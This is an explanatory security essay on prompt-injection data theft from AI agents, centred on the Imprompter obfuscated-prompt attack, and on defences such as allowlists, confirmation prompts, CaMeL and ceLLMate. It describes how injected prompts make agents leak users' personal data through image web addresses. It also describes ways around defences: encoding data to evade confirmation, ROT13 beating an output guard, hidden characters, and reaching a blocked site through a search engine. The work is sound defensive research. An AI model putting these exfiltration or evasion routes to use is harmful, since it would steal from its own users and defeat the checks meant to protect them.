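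Reports that attackers did no harm need the same care. Microsoft knew of no customers harmed through EchoLeak, and the GCVE record lists exploitation as "none". CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered that assessment three days after the flaw became public. Microsoft runs the servers involved and could look for traces of an attack. Customers usually can't, especially when the request leaves from the provider's servers, as it did in ShadowLeak.

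## How other researchers read the findings and which defences they favour

Outside readers of *Imprompter* differed over how much of it was new. Willison saw the obfuscation as the new part and treated the leak as an old problem with a known fix. He wrote that all chat interfaces should lock down Markdown images as Mistral had. Dan McInerney of the security company Protect AI told WIRED that the work improved the automation of known attacks and did not reveal a new attack surface.

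Earlier work supports McInerney. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, dates a Markdown-image attack on ChatGPT to April 2023, eighteen months before Imprompter. Pasted prompts were not new either. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discuss users who copy a malicious prompt from an attacker's website, citing the researcher Roman Samoilenko.

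McInerney nevertheless called releasing an agent that accepts arbitrary input a high-risk activity, which puts the burden on the company that ships the agent and not on Alice. Fernandes, Fu's coauthor, compared the prompt to malware. The comparison fits Alice's case well, since she runs a prompt she can't read, from a source she can't check, and it acts with her permissions. It also suggests limiting what any prompt can make an agent do, just as operating systems long ago stopped relying on users to recognise bad programs and began limiting what any program can do.

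Promptfoo's *Agent Tool Misuse Attacks* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, wrongly calls Imprompter's prompts "visually indistinguishable from benign prompts". Almost anyone could tell one from an ordinary request for help with a cover letter, even without knowing what it does. A defender who believed the entry might not warn users about unreadable prompts, although such a warning is easy to give and would stop some people from pasting them.

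### How later work uses the paper

Later writers, including Shi and colleagues, have mostly treated Imprompter as one example among many. Willison cites the LeChat leak as evidence about exfiltration, in a list of seventeen cases that also includes Slack, Amazon Q and xAI's Grok.

Three works from 2026 cite the Imprompter paper: *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security; *From Docs to Descriptions*, on the descriptions that tell an agent what a tool does; and *Blocking at the Boundary*, on auditing agents for injections that arrive in stages. These citations show that security researchers know the paper, not that they have replicated its results. The teams behind the main defences did not test them on Imprompter's prompts, so any claim about how a defence would affect such a prompt is an inference from how the defence works.

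### The dispute over restricting agents

Fu's team accepts that restricting an agent's tools protects its user, and cites Meta's assistant, which in 2024 could reach only the WolframAlpha calculator and a fixed set of websites. But *Imprompter* says such limits may be "a poor longer-term choice", and Fernandes told WIRED that limiting agents could be "counterproductive".

There is a good case for that view. People want an agent because it combines abilities. Answering a client's email may mean reading the message, looking something up in private files and sending a reply, and an assistant that can't do all three leaves the work to its user. Strict limits on mainstream products might also push people towards the riskier option of assembling their own agents. Many tools now connect to models through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, so users can combine tools from different makers.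 Willison warns that vendors cannot protect people who do this. Nobody has measured whether strict limits have this effect, but it is plausible.

Willison argues that three abilities are dangerous in combination, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. In Alice's conversation, the private data was her personal details, the untrusted content was the pasted prompt, and the way out was the image request. Removing any one of the three stops the theft, however cleverly the attacker words the prompt.

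He rejects keeping all three and adding a detector. He argues that the 95% detection rate vendors advertise is a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. The tests on Gemini support this argument, since the best prompt from a search often got past a filter that caught most of the others.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Willison addresses his advice to people who combine tools themselves. He notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the leaks on his list, usually by closing the route the data took, and he hopes for secure general-purpose assistants. Fernandes later coauthored *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a system that restricts agents. He and his coauthors cite Willison's three factors and observe that agents that operate a web browser have all of them. Their restrictions change with each task, whereas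 Meta's were the same for every user all the time.

The argument for restriction is strong for images, because a chatbot that can't load pictures from unknown servers is still nearly as useful. Email and browsing are harder to restrict without making an agent less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they ask what useful work a deliberately limited agent can do.

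### An assistant that reads email and browses

Suppose Alice has an assistant that can read her inbox, send messages and open web pages. An attacker wants it to gather her personal details and open a web address that contains them. The unreadable prompt may arrive in an email that the assistant reads, or Alice may paste it herself. The table shows the likely result under five designs.

| Design | Prompt arrives in an email | Alice pastes the prompt | A legitimate task it breaks |
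|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu of actions | Leak blocked | Leak blocked | Summarising the inbox |
| Approved web addresses only | Web leak blocked; email still open | Web leak blocked; email still open | Opening a recruiter's link to an unlisted site |
| Alice confirms each outgoing request | Depends on Alice | Depends on Alice | Long jobs that run while she is away |
| One model plans, another reads | Blocked, if the chat window also refuses outside images | Not blocked | "Do what this email asks" |
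| Browser sandbox set for each task | Requests to the attacker's site blocked | Blocked only if Alice refuses the attacker's site | A request that names no website |

The fixed menu, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern, is the strictest. The model translates a request into one of a few prepared actions and never sees the results. It cannot compose a new web address, so even a successful injection cannot use one to leak data. However, Willison points out that such an agent can send its user to a web page but cannot read an email. It suits a shop's customer-service bot far better than Alice's assistant.

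### Approved addresses

An allowlist lets the agent's software contact only approved destinations. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested this on an agent that held a secret and read attacker-controlled web content. Without an allowlist, their basic attacks failed, but attacks that reframed the request leaked the secret 31.9% of the time. With a closed allowlist, the rate was zero by construction.

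Defences that depended on wording were less reliable. An instruction telling the model not to reveal the secret "in any form" also brought the rate to zero, but the rate rose to 48.8% when that phrase was removed. A guard that decoded the model's output before checking it failed every time against ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code it did not cover. Encoding the secret does not help an attacker get past an allowlist.

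The zero holds only while the list is closed, which makes browsing difficult. If a recruiter sends Alice a link to a company she has never heard of, the assistant can't open it. Adding sites freely would solve this but bring back the weakness behind EchoLeak, where an approved service passed requests on to the attacker. A list of web addresses also doesn't cover email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes this point about sandboxes in general, noting that if the agent is allowed to send mail, an injected prompt can put the data into a plausible message.

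### Asking the user

With confirmation, the assistant shows Alice each consequential action and waits for her approval before taking it. This helps against an Imprompter prompt because the obfuscation hides the instruction but not the resulting action. In the LeChat demonstration, the web address contained the victim's name, phone number and email as ordinary text, so someone who couldn't understand the prompt would still have understood the request immediately.

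An attacker who expected a confirmation box could ask the model to encode the details first. Rahman and Kim found that their model could reliably produce five of the six encodings they tried. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe data hidden in an email using non-printing characters, which even a careful user would miss. They also note that reviewing a message is easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice interface.

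Users also tire of confirmation requests, and a person who has approved thirty harmless ones will probably approve the thirty-first. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt, who knows more about phishing than nearly all users of email assistants, fell for a phishing message while jetlagged. These works do not measure how many tasks users abandon or how many bad requests they approve, so how serious these problems are remains a matter of judgement.

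### Separating instructions from data

Separation keeps the user's commands apart from text that a stranger may have written. In 2023, Willison proposed doing this with two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the user's email. The privileged model never sees the email or the quarantined model's results, which it handles only by label.

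Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. Suppose Alice says, "Send Bob the document he asked for. His address is in the meeting notes." The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, and if an attacker has tampered with them, it may return the attacker's address. The privileged model then sends the document there without detecting the problem.

Their system, CaMeL, closes the gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. The privileged model writes Alice's request as a short program, and a special interpreter runs it. When the program reaches the step that sends the document, the interpreter has a record that the address came from an untrusted file. If Alice's policy doesn't allow that address, the interpreter can block the message or ask her. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that CaMeL "seems like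 an important advance", and Willison called it the first credible mitigation he had seen that didn't add more AI.

The measured loss in task completion is moderate. The revised CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, reports that the system completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss varies by type of request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant seldom needs to let a message decide which actions it takes, so most requests would still work. A request such as "Do what this email asks" would fail, because the model that plans the steps never reads the email.

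An unreadable prompt in Alice's inbox could still hijack the quarantined model. That model cannot open a web address, but its summary could include the code for an image. If the assistant displayed that summary to Alice, the chat window would request the image from a web address. A developer who restricted the model's tools but not the display would leave open the channel that Imprompter used. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that an agent's output must also not be able to carry data out through embedded links.

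The same team describes a harder problem, which arises with natural requests such as "Reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting." If the sender is an attacker, the legitimate task and the theft are nearly the same action. The quarantined model that drafts the reply has access to whatever private data the task calls for and can hide some of it in the text.

A simpler form of separation has the model choose its tools before it reads any outside data, and the software then disables the rest. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, using GPT-4o, now an old model, as a simulated banking assistant. In 16 tasks it cut the success rate of attacks from around 20% to 3.1%, but the agent also completed fewer of its ordinary tasks. Repeating the user's request after every tool call cut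 the rate to zero in the same test. On a larger set of 48 tasks, repeating the request lost most of its effect, and no defence reached zero. A detector made by Protect AI, McInerney's company, came close to zero but substantially reduced the number of tasks the agent completed.

### Sandboxing the browser

Agents that click and type in a browser are difficult to restrict by tool, because the same click action can open a message or delete it. Meng and colleagues found that an agent blocked from going directly to a site still reached it by searching for it on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

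ceLLMate therefore checks the requests that the browser sends. A website publishes a list matching each kind of request to an action, such as viewing a shopping cart or placing an order. Given the user's task, a language model picks the smallest set of permissions that will do, the user confirms them, and a browser extension refuses everything else. The model making this choice sees only the user's request and the prepared list of permissions, so text on a web page can't influence it.

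To test enforcement, the team wrote scripts that carried out the attacker's actions directly, as though an injection had already taken complete control of the agent. The extension blocked all 12, including attempts to steal access tokens from the software platform GitLab. Because the scripts used no prompt, the result applies to unreadable prompts as much as to plain ones. It was also close to guaranteed, since every script needed an action that the permissions ruled out. The team says ceLLMate cannot stop an attacker from misusing a permitted action, for example by putting stolen data into a comment that the agent is allowed to post.

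The extension slowed browsing only slightly, adding between 1.0 and 2.1 seconds to a series of page visits that took 13.9 seconds without it. Meng and colleagues did not measure completed tasks across many websites, but their tests of the permission step give some idea of how often the extension would make tasks fail. Three leading models chose the right permissions for at least 94% of tasks in each category. Some errors granted too much access and others too little. For example, a model asked to create a list and rename it allowed only the creation, which would have stopped the task halfway.

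ceLLMate grants no access when a request names no website, so a vague request such as "Buy a coffee maker" fails. The design also needs websites to publish their lists and keep them current, and the team had to write GitLab's by hand. Where a list is missing or incomplete, the user must rely on the model's own resistance to attack.

### When Alice pastes the prompt

All of the separation designs assume that the user's own input is safe. Alizadeh and colleagues state this assumption in their threat model, which excludes users who copy prompts from untrusted sources. Imprompter's experiments covered that case.

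If Alice pastes the prompt into CaMeL, the privileged model receives it as her command and may write a program that collects her details and opens the attacker's address. The interpreter would probably allow this, since both the data and the address appear to come from her. The published prompts might not work, because the researchers computed them to make a chatbot produce tool calls, not a program. An attacker could try to compute new prompts that produce one.

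ceLLMate has a related weakness. It reads the user's request to decide which websites the task needs, and an Imprompter prompt contains the attacker's web address. The permission step could therefore propose the attacker's site as a necessary one. Alice would still have to approve it, and an unfamiliar site in a request about a cover letter ought to look odd. But she has already decided to trust a prompt she couldn't read.

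Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose one defence against pasted attacks, which they call context minimisation. The system turns the user's message into a narrow query, deletes the message, and writes its answer from the query's results alone. A furniture shop's chatbot can work this way because "How much is the sofa?" reduces to a database lookup. But Alice's assistant can't delete her letter, because it needs the text in order to improve it, and it cannot distinguish the strange lines pasted above the letter from her own writing.
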